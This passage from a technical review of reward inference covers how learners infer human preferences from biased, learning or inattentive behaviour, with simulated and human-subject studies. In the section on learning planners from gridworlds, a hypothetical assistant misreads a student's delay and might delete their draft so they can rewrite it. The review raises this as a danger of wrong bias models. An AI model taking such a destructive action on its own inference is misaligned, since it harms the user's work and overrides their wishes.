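The paper also proves a bound on how much value the learner can lose, but the bound is too loose to support the finding in problems of this size. With a true discount of 0.99 and an assumed one of 0.9, one of its two terms is 90% of the largest possible loss. The evidence comes from the simulations, which measure how well the learner reproduces the expert's actions. A learner that infers the wrong reward can still reproduce them if it plans with the same wrong discount it used to infer that reward, because the two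 errors partly cancel. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a shorter horizon to recover the reward itself more accurately.

### People who are still learning

The human models so far assume that a person's policy stays the same throughout the demonstrations. But someone who has just started controlling a robot or joined a music service will change their behaviour as they learn what works and what they like. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated such novices and compared them with people who had settled into a Boltzmann-rational policy.

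The simulated novices keep a running estimate of the value of each action. The estimates start at zero and change after each episode, and the novice chooses by applying the Boltzmann formula to the current estimates. The learner goes through the novice's history once for each candidate θ. It computes what rewards the novice would have received under that θ, how the estimates would have changed, and how probable the novice's next choices would have been. To do this, the learner needs the novice's starting estimates and update rule.

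A small example shows why a novice can reveal more. A person chooses twice between two actions. Action A usually leads to an apple and action B to a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The learner has to infer which fruit the person prefers.

A settled person who likes apples tends to choose A, but only slightly when ε is close to 0.5, because the choice then hardly affects which fruit they get. A novice's first choice is random and reveals nothing. Their second depends on how much they liked the fruit they received. If they chose A and got an apple, they tend to choose A again if they liked it and switch if they didn't. The learner sees which fruit arrived, so the swaps don't obscure this pattern.

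Suppose the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other −1, that β = 1, and that the novice takes their first experience at face value. The information from the two choices, out of a possible 1 bit, is then:

| Chance of a swap (ε) | Settled person | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.20 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.4 | 0.06 bits | 0.16 bits |
| 0.5 | 0 bits | 0.16 bits |

The novice is wrong about the world, because one apple is weak evidence about action A when ε is 0.4. But an observer can infer their preference from their overreaction to it.

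Giles and Chan extended this to a problem with four possible rewards that differ only by potential shaping, which shifts reward between earlier and later steps. A Boltzmann-rational person whose estimates have settled behaves identically under all four, but a novice behaves differently because their early estimates depend on the rewards they have received so far. With β = 5, the learner became almost certain of the true reward within 500 episodes. However, the same behaviour is optimal under all four rewards in that environment, so knowing the true one would not help the learner make better decisions there.

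The main experiment used another icy 5 × 5 grid, with one hole and 25 possible rewards. Novices revealed more about their rewards than settled people at β = 2, but less at β = 10. At high β, settled people act consistently enough to give a clear signal, and a novice's ignorance removes more information than their changes of mind add. At low β, the settled person's signal is weak, so the novice's changes of mind are comparatively informative. One type of novice even became more informative as the ice became more slippery, perhaps because slipping slows their learning and makes their behaviour change more.

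In small random problems, each episode from a novice typically revealed less than one from a settled person, but 200 episodes from a novice revealed more in total. A settled person keeps behaving in much the same way, so later episodes add little new information. A novice's episodes show reactions to many different experiences, including bad ones.

Not everyone who is still learning is informative in this way. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to the one that seemed best. The rewards don't affect which options this person tries, so the exploration reveals nothing about the rewards, and the final choice reveals only which option seemed best.

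#### Mistaking a novice for an expert

Giles and Chan also gave the learner the wrong model in the gridworld at β = 2. After 181 episodes, a learner that treated novices as settled, or settled people as novices, assigned the true reward an average probability barely above the initial 4%.

That average may include larger failures. A learner that always gives the truth a probability of 5% has a log loss of 3.0, slightly better than the prior's 3.22. A learner that is certain of the truth in one case out of 20, and gives it a probability of one in a million in the rest, has the same average probability but a log loss of about 13. So an average slightly above 4% is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that a wrong model can be worse than the prior by log loss.

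When the learner wrongly modelled novices as settled people, the earliest episodes were the most misleading, and inference improved as the novices' behaviour approached what the model predicted. Giles and Chan see this as support for the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording starts. But when the learner has the right model, discarding the rehearsal can waste useful data. For one type of novice, the early episodes were the most informative, because a change in behaviour is easier to trace to a particular experience when there have been only a few.

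As with myopia, an approximately correct model was often enough. The novices' updating rule had a parameter λ, between 0 and 1, that set how much they relied on the rewards that actually followed an action rather than their own estimates of what would follow. When the true λ was 0.5, the learner gave the true reward at least 20% probability for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. Only the largest errors in the assumed λ did about as badly as treating the novice as settled.

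### Habits that give away a destination

A person's habits can also be informative when they don't make behaviour less efficient. Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, describe someone who leaves home either for a grocery store to the northeast or for work to the southeast. Two equally short routes lead to the store, and this person nearly always takes the one that starts north, through a park. If they set off east one morning, they are probably going to work.

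An observer who assumes only that people take shortest routes learns nothing about where someone is going from seeing them head east, because east is an equally good start for the store and for work. But suppose the person starts east on 5% of trips to the store and 50% of trips to work. If the two destinations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person is going to work is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05), or 91%.

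Elhadad and colleagues tested this idea on a 9 × 9 grid with two goals. The simulated person always went north and then east to one goal, and east and then south to the other. Their method learned a separate policy for each goal by imitating seven example routes, and then identified the policy that best matched the beginning of a new route. They compared it with a method that learns by trial and error how to reach each goal and assumes people act accordingly.

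They scored both methods by F₁, which combines the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. With 20% to 40% of the route visible, the imitation method scored 1.0 and the other method scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about the same as guessing. The other method had mostly learned routes that started east for both goals, so it could not distinguish the goals from an eastward start.

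The paper's other experiments let us separate the benefit of the habit from the harm of the wrong model. When people took ordinary shortest routes to the same two goals and 20% of the route was visible, the three versions of the imitation method scored between 0.87 and 0.92. The habit therefore raised their scores by about 0.1, though part of this could be chance because scores varied between runs. The method that assumed optimal behaviour scored 0.93 on the ordinary routes, and its score fell by about 0.5 or more when people had habits. The harm from the wrong model was therefore larger than the benefit from the bias, as in Chan and colleagues' experiments.

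The method that assumed optimal behaviour did better than all three versions of the imitation method when the routes were ordinary shortest routes, there were two or four possible goals, and only 10% of the route was visible. It had effectively been given a correct model, while the imitation method had to learn one from a few examples.

These results are about identifying a person's goal from a known list, which is much easier than inferring how much the person values each thing. The training examples were also labelled with the person's destination, which avoids the usual difficulty of separating bias from reward. Whether a learner can estimate a bias without such labels is a separate question. It is also unclear whether walking through the park is a bias when it takes no longer than the other route. The person may simply like parks, in which case the habit belongs in the reward.

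### The limits of a simulated person

In the experiments where a bias or a period of learning made behaviour more informative, the learner used the same equations that had generated the behaviour. No psychologist can describe a real person that exactly, so these experiments measure the most a learner could gain. The experiments with a wrong parameter or the wrong kind of myopia cover only small departures from a matching model.

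Each of Chan and colleagues' simulated people also had a single bias of constant strength. A real driver may be myopic, optimistic and tired, and more optimistic on some days than on others. One bias may hide what another would have revealed. If an optimist overrates the chance of reaching a distant reward but disregards it because they are also myopic, they may behave towards it like someone with neither bias.

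Simulations also cannot show how often a bias is informative in everyday life, because that depends on which decisions people face. In the street example, the same myopia could reveal the café's value or hide it, depending on which values were possible. The proportion of randomly generated problems in which myopia is informative is therefore weak evidence of how often it is informative in traffic or in a shop.

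Chan and colleagues propose training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task, so that the learner would at least know what kind of bias to expect. But a person told to be short-sighted might not do it the way the equation describes. They might, for instance, ignore distant rewards but still avoid distant dangers, and the learner's model would again be wrong.

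## Estimating the bias instead of assuming it

In the proofs and simulations, the learners that gained from biased behaviour already knew what the bias was. The designer of a real system would have to estimate it, most obviously from the person's behaviour. But the learner would then have to infer both the planner and the reward from the same observations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour can separate the two without further assumptions.

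### Five explanations for one donut

Suppose someone on the street always takes the donut next door instead of walking on to the café past the corner. At least five pairs of planner and reward explain this:

| Planner | Reward | Better lunch under this reward (discount 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward, discount 0.9 | Donut 4, café 3 | Donut |
| Maximises reward, discount 0.5 | Donut 4, café 6 | Café |
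| Minimises reward, discount 0.9 | Donut −4, café −3 | Café |
| Takes whatever pays most immediately | 1 for doing what the person does, 0 for anything else | Donut |
| Takes the donut whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | Neither |

An assistant that wanted to fetch this person a better lunch would act differently depending on which pair it inferred.

Some of these explanations predict different behaviour in other environments. If the café moved next door, the myopic person with θ = 6 would switch to it, and the far-sighted person with θ = 3 would not. But no change to the street can separate the far-sighted maximiser from the minimiser, because the minimiser has the opposite rewards and minimises them, which produces the same behaviour in every environment. A learner that chose the wrong one would think the person wants whatever they most want to avoid, and further observations would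 never correct the mistake.

The general theorem has a one-line proof. A planner p and a reward R are *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π, any reward can be paired with the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives, and that pair is compatible with π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so the difficulty does not come from a lack of data.

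This is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because an unknown planner makes every ranking possible. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, under some reward it loses at least half as much, relative to the best policy, as the worst policy could lose under any reward. For example, if two options are each worth between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. An assistant that always picks the same option can lose 2, and one that flips a coin can still lose 1 on average.

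### Simplicity does not single out the right pair

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether this would work for reward inference. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

Running the planner on the reward in any compatible pair produces the policy. A few more lines of code can turn that policy into either of the last two pairs in the table, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate*. So if the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair has length K, a degenerate pair needs a program of length at most K + c, where c is the length of the extra code and is small in a reasonable programming language.

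We want the learner to find the pair that describes the person's real wants and biases. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's prior probability. If this pair took 100 bits more than a degenerate one, the prior odds against it would be about 10³⁰ to 1. Observations could not change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer, but do not prove it. They support the conjecture with examples of how much detail such a pair would need. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to specify the size of this bias in each case. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and can change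 their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, nobody has found a simple procedure for separating wants from biases, despite a long search.

These arguments show that the reasonable pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. If people's behaviour comes from wants and imperfect planning, the shortest program for the policy might work by running the reasonable pair. The degenerate pairs would then be no simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann's best answer is that the reasonable pair also determines how far each action falls short of the best one. This shortfall varies between situations for the reasonable pair but is constant for a degenerate one. Unless some simple calculation can extract the shortfall from the policy, the reasonable pair must contain more information than the policy. Whether such a calculation exists is an open question.

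The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because simplicity gives the learner little reason to prefer a reward to its exact opposite. A program that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest, and a list of penalties is as short as a list of rewards.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but a learner could still satisfy this requirement by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

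False beliefs can create the same ambiguity as a reversed planner. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only four tens can beat. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. Her call is consistent with two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and think, from the cards alone, that Bob is unlikely to have four tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he does have them.

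If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether her code estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. That would help only if we knew what each variable stood for, and we mostly don't know the equivalent for a human brain. We could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but only because we already assume a great deal about how people's actions relate to what they want.

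### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that can't be learned from observation alone. People must share many of them, because they often agree about what someone else wants and where they went wrong. Evans and colleagues gave human judges the same short episodes as their algorithm, which inferred preferences, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting together. The judges made the same kinds of inferences, attributing odd choices to temptation or ignorance instead of random error. The algorithm could do this because its designers had specified which biases to consider.

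Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried using weaker assumptions. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This assumption, combined with a preference for simple planners, makes it harder to explain behaviour in each task with a separate arbitrary rule. It does not exclude the reversed pair, because a person could consistently minimise the negated reward in every task.

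To rule out the possibility that a person is minimising reward, the learner must either know the reward in some of the tasks or assume that the person is close to rational, which a minimiser is not. For example, if the learner knows that a person values a donut at 4 and an empty plate at 0, and the person takes the donut, it can conclude that they are not minimising reward.

Each assumption can fail. People may have different biases in different tasks because they learned separate rules of thumb for each. Someone has to supply the known rewards, and asking people what they want is unreliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of the questions can change the answers. Researchers who fit β to real people's feedback, or who use a language model to detect bias in single judgements, also need an independent standard for which answer was better.

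### Learning the planner from many gridworlds

Shah and colleagues use the example of a graduate student to illustrate the danger of assuming the wrong bias. The student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and finishes late because they underestimated the work. A learner that explained the delay by hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and might then delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

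They instead trained a neural network to act as the planner. They used a value iteration network, whose layers imitate repeated rounds of the Bellman update but whose weights can change to fit the data. The network takes a map and a reward and outputs a policy. To make the network reproduce the person's behaviour, the learner can adjust the weights while holding the rewards fixed, or adjust the rewards while holding the weights fixed.

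The simulated people navigated randomly generated 14 × 14 grids, each with seven squares that gave or took away reward. One person planned optimally and the others had one of five biases:

- A naive hyperbolic discounter gives in to a small reward on the way to a large one.
- A sophisticated hyperbolic discounter foresees the temptation and makes a detour to avoid it.
- A myopic person sees only nearby rewards.
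- An overconfident person underestimates the risk of slipping off course.
- An underconfident person overestimates that risk.

Shah and colleagues also simulated a version of each of the six who made random errors, for a total of 12 people.

The learner was given 8,000 policies from each person. In one version it was also given the rewards for 7,000 of the grids, used them to train the planner network, and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the second version it was given none of the rewards, so it first trained the network to copy a simulated optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to copy either an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner and did not adapt it to the person.

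They scored each method by how much true reward an optimal planner would earn if it pursued the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their results separately for people with and without random errors gives:

| Human model | Without random errors | With random errors | All 12 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann-rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
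| Network, learned with some rewards known | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network, learned assuming near-optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, set up for an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, both learned planners beat both fixed assumptions. But much of that advantage came from discovering whether the person makes random errors, which is not a bias. For people without such errors, the learned planners did no better than assuming optimality, even though five of the six people were biased. For people who did make errors, the learned planner that assumed near-optimality beat the Boltzmann assumption by only about one point.

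The best evidence that the network learned a bias comes from the two hyperbolic discounters with random errors. The learner scored about 99% for both when it was given some of the rewards, compared with 77% and 75% under the Boltzmann assumption. Without any known rewards it scored 76% and 77%, so nearly all of the gain depended on having those rewards.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner was much smaller than the loss from using a neural network to plan. When the person was optimal, an exact planner scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the learner with known rewards and 88.5% for the one that assumed near-optimality. For people who had a bias but made no random errors, the exact planner averaged 95% even though it didn't model their biases, about nine points more than either learned planner.

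This conclusion does not hold for people who make random errors. For them, the exact planner scored only 48%, and over all 12 people it did worse than both learned planners. Shah and colleagues report no exact planner tuned to each person's errors, so the experiment doesn't show how a carefully fitted conventional model would compare. The scoring also penalises a learner very little for errors in rewards other than the highest. As they point out, a learner that knows which square is best can do nearly as well as possible in these grids by going there and staying.

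One of their checks illustrates the impossibility theorem. They removed the initial training on an optimal planner and let the learner adjust the planner and the rewards in turn. This made the inferred reward much worse without lowering predictive accuracy. After watching an optimal person, the learner predicted 63.0% of the person's actions in new grids, compared with 62.8% when it had the initial training, but the reward it inferred earned −4% of the maximum, compared with 86%.

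Chan and colleagues note that Shah and colleagues attributed the limited benefit to the network. Chan and colleagues' learners gained much more, but those learners planned exactly and did not have to estimate the bias.

### Estimating what a driver notices

A more recent approach starts with a detailed theory of one bias and estimates only its strength. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) study drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. A driver who grew up with icy winters may look out for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may overlook it.

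In their model, the driver first chooses a set of objects to notice, called a *construal*, and then drives optimally as if nothing else existed. For a construal C in situation s, the probability of choosing it is

P(C | s) ∝ exp( V(s, π_C) − |C| + Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(s, C) )

The first term, V(s, π_C), is how well the driver would really do if they noticed only the objects in C. The second subtracts 1 for each object noticed, because attention takes effort. The last term is the bias. In the simplest version, φᵢ counts the noticed objects of kind i, and the weight λᵢ is positive if the driver tends to notice that kind and negative if they tend to overlook it.

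The learner observes only the driving, so it has to consider every construal the driver might have had. For each one, it multiplies the probability of the construal by the probability of the observed actions given that construal. It then adds up these products and searches for the weights that maximize the total.

#### A thousand simulated drivers

Banerjee and colleagues first tested the method on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. The reward is 100 for reaching the goal, −10 for hitting a cone and −100 for hitting a parked car, which also ends the trip. Ice carries no penalty itself, but it makes the car slip sideways 40% of the time. In one layout, a driver with an ice weight of −10 crosses the first of two ice patches and avoids the second, while a driver with a weight of −100 crosses both and risks sliding into the parked cars.

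They simulated 1,000 drivers with random weights between −50 and 50 for ice, cones and parked cars. Each driver made five trips in each of 25 layouts. The learner recovered the weights for ice and cones well but was much less accurate for parked cars.

This follows from the formula. If a parked car blocks the road, failing to notice it turns a gain of 100 into a loss of 100, a difference of about 200. With a weight of −50, the log odds of noticing the car are roughly 200 − 1 − 50 = 149, and with a weight of +50 they are 249, so both drivers are practically certain to notice it. If the car is far from the road, the weight affects whether the driver notices it, but the driving is the same either way. Hitting a cone loses the driver only 10, so a bias of the same size can determine whether they hit one.

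A learner can infer a bias, like a reward, only if it changes behaviour. In this model, people pay attention when a mistake would have very bad consequences, so the learner finds out least about their habits around the most dangerous objects.

#### When a reward cannot explain inattention

Banerjee and colleagues also asked whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain an inattentive driver by inferring an unusual reward. They chose a layout with several ice patches, some between cones, and generated 100 trips by a driver who tended to overlook ice (weight −10) and notice cones (weight +10).

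The standard learner had the true reward and could add bonuses for driving on ice, including one for ice between cones. It could also adjust the discount factor, the rationality coefficient and a separate rate of random actions. Even so, it fitted the trips poorly. The real driver crossed two of the patches between cones about equally often, but the fitted model crossed mainly the first. It also drove more erratically and sometimes missed the goal. The attention model fitted the same data much better.

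Banerjee and colleagues picked this one layout to show that such a failure is possible, and the attention model had an advantage because it had generated the data. The extra rewards were also quite limited. A learner free to assign any reward to any action could have matched how often the driver took each action in each place, because a suitable reward exists for any policy that gives every action some probability.

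Even that learner would have missed a pattern in the errors. The simulated driver overlooks the same objects for a whole trip, so one mistake makes a related mistake later in the trip more likely. A Boltzmann model treats the two mistakes as independent, just as it does the commuter's repeated choices of the longer route. Repeated mistakes of this kind might help a learner distinguish inattention from an unusual preference.

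#### Scenes from real roads

The last experiment used ten scenes of recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in which the driver had to merge, change lanes or give way. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, and a neural network trained to drive in the simulator controlled the remaining car.

To simulate inattention, Banerjee and colleagues hid all but one of the other vehicles from this network. With 15 vehicles nearby, the learner then had to consider only 15 construals instead of the 32,768 possible combinations. Three weights determined which vehicle the driver noticed, based on how far it was from straight ahead, how much its direction differed from the driver's, and whether it was getting closer.

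The learner recovered all three weights reliably for 215 simulated drivers. It needed 80 nine-second trips per driver, or 12 minutes of driving, and more data improved the estimates only slightly. Once the simulator had calculated the value of each construal, estimating one driver's weights took about three and a half minutes on a laptop.

Both recovery experiments gave the learner the true reward, so they show that it can estimate a bias when the reward is known, which is the easier half of the problem. Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring attention and reward together to future work. The traffic was real, but the inattentive drivers were simulated with the same equations that the learner used to interpret them. The model also doesn't allow for a driver watching several vehicles at once or noticing a new hazard halfway through a manoeuvre, as real drivers may.

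*Robots That Know What to Ask* describes a way to learn about attention and reward together by changing what the person attends to. The robot first collects demonstrations without guidance. It then asks for more, telling the person to attend to the features it is still unsure about. In the model, the reward stays the same and only the rationality coefficients change, becoming high for the features the robot mentioned and low for the rest. If the person still disregards a feature after this reminder, they probably don't care about it. The designers set these coefficients themselves, so the method depends on people following the instruction.

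### What economists assume

Economists have worked out which assumptions allow behaviour to determine preferences uniquely. Assumptions are needed because the unknowns far outnumber the observations. In a problem with 10 states and two actions, a policy consists of 10 independent probabilities. It depends on 20 rewards, 180 probabilities describing what the person believes each action will do, and a discount factor, which makes 201 unknowns.

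According to Rawat and Rust, economists usually reduce this number by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real transition probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from data. They often also fix the discount factor in advance. That still leaves 20 unknown rewards to infer from 10 observed probabilities. Behaviour then determines the reward only up to potential shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out. To determine the reward fully, the analyst can assume that it follows a formula with few parameters, or that every state has one *anchor action* whose reward is already known.

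We can sometimes separate discounting from preferences by observing people in more than one environment. Suppose we know that the donut is worth 4, walking itself is worth 0 and β = 1. On the original street, the person walks on 27% of the time, which means they value walking on at 3. When the café is next door, they choose it 88% of the time, so they value the meal at 6. The discount factor must therefore be 3/6 = 0.5. Observations from a third street, with the café one step further away, would let us estimate β as well. The known value of the donut also rules out the reversed pair.

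This estimate is accurate only if the anchor is correct. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.9, but they dislike the walk, which is worth −1 to them. They then value walking on at −1 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.4. An analyst who assumes that walking is worth 0 would infer a discount factor of 4.4/6 = 0.73 and conclude that the person is myopic. The model would fit both streets perfectly. But if a free shuttle replaced the walk and took the same time, the analyst would expect this person to choose the café 60% of the time, when the true figure would be 80%.

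Rawat and Rust make the same point about anchor actions in general, and give an example where the assumption is easier to defend. In a 2026 study of serialised fiction, Lee, Sudhir and Wang assume that a reader who stops reading gets a payoff of zero from then on. Other studies rely on variation between people or environments. Yao and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing experts with different planning horizons can identify both the rewards and the discount factors. Even when several rewards fit the data, some predictions are safe because all of those rewards imply them.

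To estimate beliefs, economists need to know the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, who assume that a server gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, and some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, they can infer from the direction of each serve how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. They attribute the players' suboptimal serving to distorted beliefs. Banerjee and colleagues used the same strategy for attention, but the tennis study uses real people and a reward that follows from the rules of the game.

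Outside such cases, the standard assumptions exclude many of the biases a learner would want to estimate. Assuming rational expectations rules out optimism and an illusion of control, and fixing the discount factor rules out unrecognised myopia. Methods that learn directly from recorded transitions do not need to specify anyone's beliefs, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly assume rational expectations. Rawat and Rust also find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited rationality, or on telling whether a bad choice came from false beliefs or from an inability to work out the best action.

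## Studies with human demonstrators

The tennis study could treat the reward as known because the rules of the game fix it. In experiments with volunteers, researchers usually assign the reward. They tell participants which landing pad to aim for or how many points each colour is worth, then check whether the learner can infer this from the participants' behaviour. This gives them a true answer to compare against, but it tests whether the learner can infer a goal that people have just accepted, which may be easier than inferring what people want in everyday life.

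### Ten people and an imitation of them

Hong and colleagues tested whether the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the human model improves, as their second theorem predicts. They began with simulated people in three small gridworlds. Each person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some people underestimated this risk and favoured the goal too much, while others were myopic and favoured the waypoint. The learner inferred the value of the goal on the assumption that everyone was noisily rational.

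The error in the inferred reward grew with the KL divergence between the person's policy and the assumed one, but less than proportionally. In one grid, a small mistake about the risk caused both an unusually large reward error and an unusually large divergence, so the divergence predicted the reward error better than the size of the mistake did.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft on a pad. θ was the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the thrusters push sideways, and others had not finished learning the game.

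Ten people then played a version with simpler controls. They generally failed to allow for gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. Hong and colleagues pooled these games and trained a policy to imitate them, then used that policy as the human in the experiment. The learner modelled the human as following the imitation policy with probability α and playing near-optimally the rest of the time. As α increased, the error in the inferred position of the pad fell, and no small modelling error produced a very wrong answer.

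The result suggests that people's actual mistakes with gravity are not like the adversarial deviations in the first theorem. However, the design guarantees part of the improvement. At α = 1, the human model is the policy that produced the behaviour. For smaller α, the mixture gives every action at least α times its true probability, so the divergence cannot exceed −log α, which is 0.69 at α = 0.5 and 0.11 at α = 0.9. Improving a human model by studying how people misjudge gravity carries no such guarantee, because the new model might still give almost no probability to something players often do.

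The imitation policy also averages ten people's behaviour. If one player is cautious and another is reckless, the policy behaves like a player who is sometimes cautious and sometimes reckless, and any mistakes in the imitation count as human behaviour. The experiment therefore doesn't show how accurately a learner could infer where a particular participant was trying to land.

### Players who misjudge the physics

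Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, had already studied the same game with 12 people. They tried to explain the crashes instead of imitating them. They assumed that players plan almost optimally for the physics they believe in, even if those physics are wrong. Their learner replaces the true transition probabilities in the Bellman update with the player's believed ones, which it estimates by searching for the values that make the player's actions most probable.

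This search requires more than one task in which the learner already knows the reward. If the learner had only seen people fly to a single pad, any key press could be explained by the player thinking that every key leads to that pad. Watching the same person aim for several different pads rules this explanation out.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated people. On a 7 × 7 grid, the simulated person mixed up the controls, for instance expecting the "left" key to move them down. A standard method that assumed they understood the controls failed to learn the reward. When the learner first estimated the person's beliefs about the controls from tasks with known rewards, the same method recovered the reward accurately. Another method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, beat random guessing but did much worse than estimating the beliefs first. That fits Armstrong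 and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from rewards.

With real players, the learner inferred where the player wanted the spacecraft to be a moment later. After a short practice, each participant played 45 games with assistance and 45 without, with the pad in nine different positions. The players' actions made most sense for a game that ran more slowly than the real one, with weaker gravity and thrusters. So whenever a player pressed a key, the assistant calculated where the spacecraft would have gone in the slower game, then chose the action that would take it there in the real one.

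With this assistance, players landed on the pad significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The assistant used a model fitted to earlier participants. Fitting the model afterwards to each participant's own unassisted games gave the same result, which suggests the players made similar mistakes.

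It is less clear that these mistakes came from false beliefs. The assisted spacecraft flew 30% more slowly on average, and a slower spacecraft is easier to land whatever the player believes. The experiment did not compare this assistant with one that simply slowed everything down. A player who understood the physics but reacted too late might also look like someone who expected a slower game. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. These explanations could all justify the same assistance in this game but would predict different behaviour in a game that allowed more time to think.

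### Fitting β to each kind of feedback

A simpler approach is to keep the Boltzmann model and estimate how error-prone the person is. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested this for three kinds of feedback. A person could demonstrate a route, choose the better of two routes, or stop a robot partway along its route.

The simulations used a 10 × 10 grid of coloured tiles, with an unknown reward for each of four colours. The simulated person first pursued four known rewards, giving five pieces of feedback for each, and the learner used this feedback to estimate β. It then used the fitted β to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. The score was regret, which is 0 if the resulting behaviour is the best possible and 1 if it is no better than random.

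A learner that always assumed β = 1 did much worse than one that used a fitted β when people were more error-prone than β = 1 implies, and about as well when they were more reliable. So overestimating a person's rationality did more harm than underestimating it.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If β is set too high, a single mistake can almost rule out the true reward, whereas setting it too low mainly slows learning.

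Ghosal and colleagues also claim to prove that when a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is always among the most likely ones, whatever β the learner assumes. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the Boltzmann formula, and the one-state problem is a counterexample. In that problem, a person with θ = 1 who never makes mistakes always takes the first action, and a learner that assumes β = 1 treats this as evidence for θ = 2. The learner still picks the right action. Similarly, underestimating β in the simulations barely affected regret but increased the squared error in the inferred rewards.

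#### When the errors are systematic

Real people's errors are not purely random, so Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people who were myopic, optimistic or inclined to remember only the peak of an experience. No value of β describes such a person exactly, but fitting β still reduced regret for the myopic and peak-focused people. For someone with both of these biases, regret was 0.37 when the learner assumed β = 1, 0.11 when it fitted β, and 0.05 when it had an exact model of the biases, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1. In other cases, regret was often much higher with a fitted β than with the exact model.

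Fitting β did not help with optimists. The best-fitting β for an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a value estimated on known rewards was unreliable for new ones. The behaviour of some very optimistic people also did not match that of a noisily rational person with any of the rewards considered.

A learner can predict a person's behaviour well without identifying the true reward. For example, a person with an extremely low discount factor of 0.1 behaves much like a noisily rational person, but many different rewards explain that behaviour almost equally well.

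#### When comparisons reveal more than demonstrations

A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because the person chooses from all possible routes rather than just two, but Ghosal and colleagues found that it does so only if the person is fairly reliable. When both kinds of feedback had the same low β, the best comparison was more informative than the best demonstration.

A buffet shows how this can happen. Suppose a person likes exactly one of four dishes, which is worth 1 to them. The buffet also has eight other dishes that the learner knows are worth 0 to this person, like the three they don't like. In a demonstration, the person takes any of the 12 dishes. In a comparison, the learner asks them to choose between two of the four possible favourites. One choice then reveals the following amount of information, out of a possible 2 bits:

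| β | Demonstration | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.014 bits | 0.022 bits |
| 1 | 0.071 bits | 0.080 bits |
| 2 | 0.38 bits | 0.24 bits |
| 5 | 1.74 bits | 0.47 bits |

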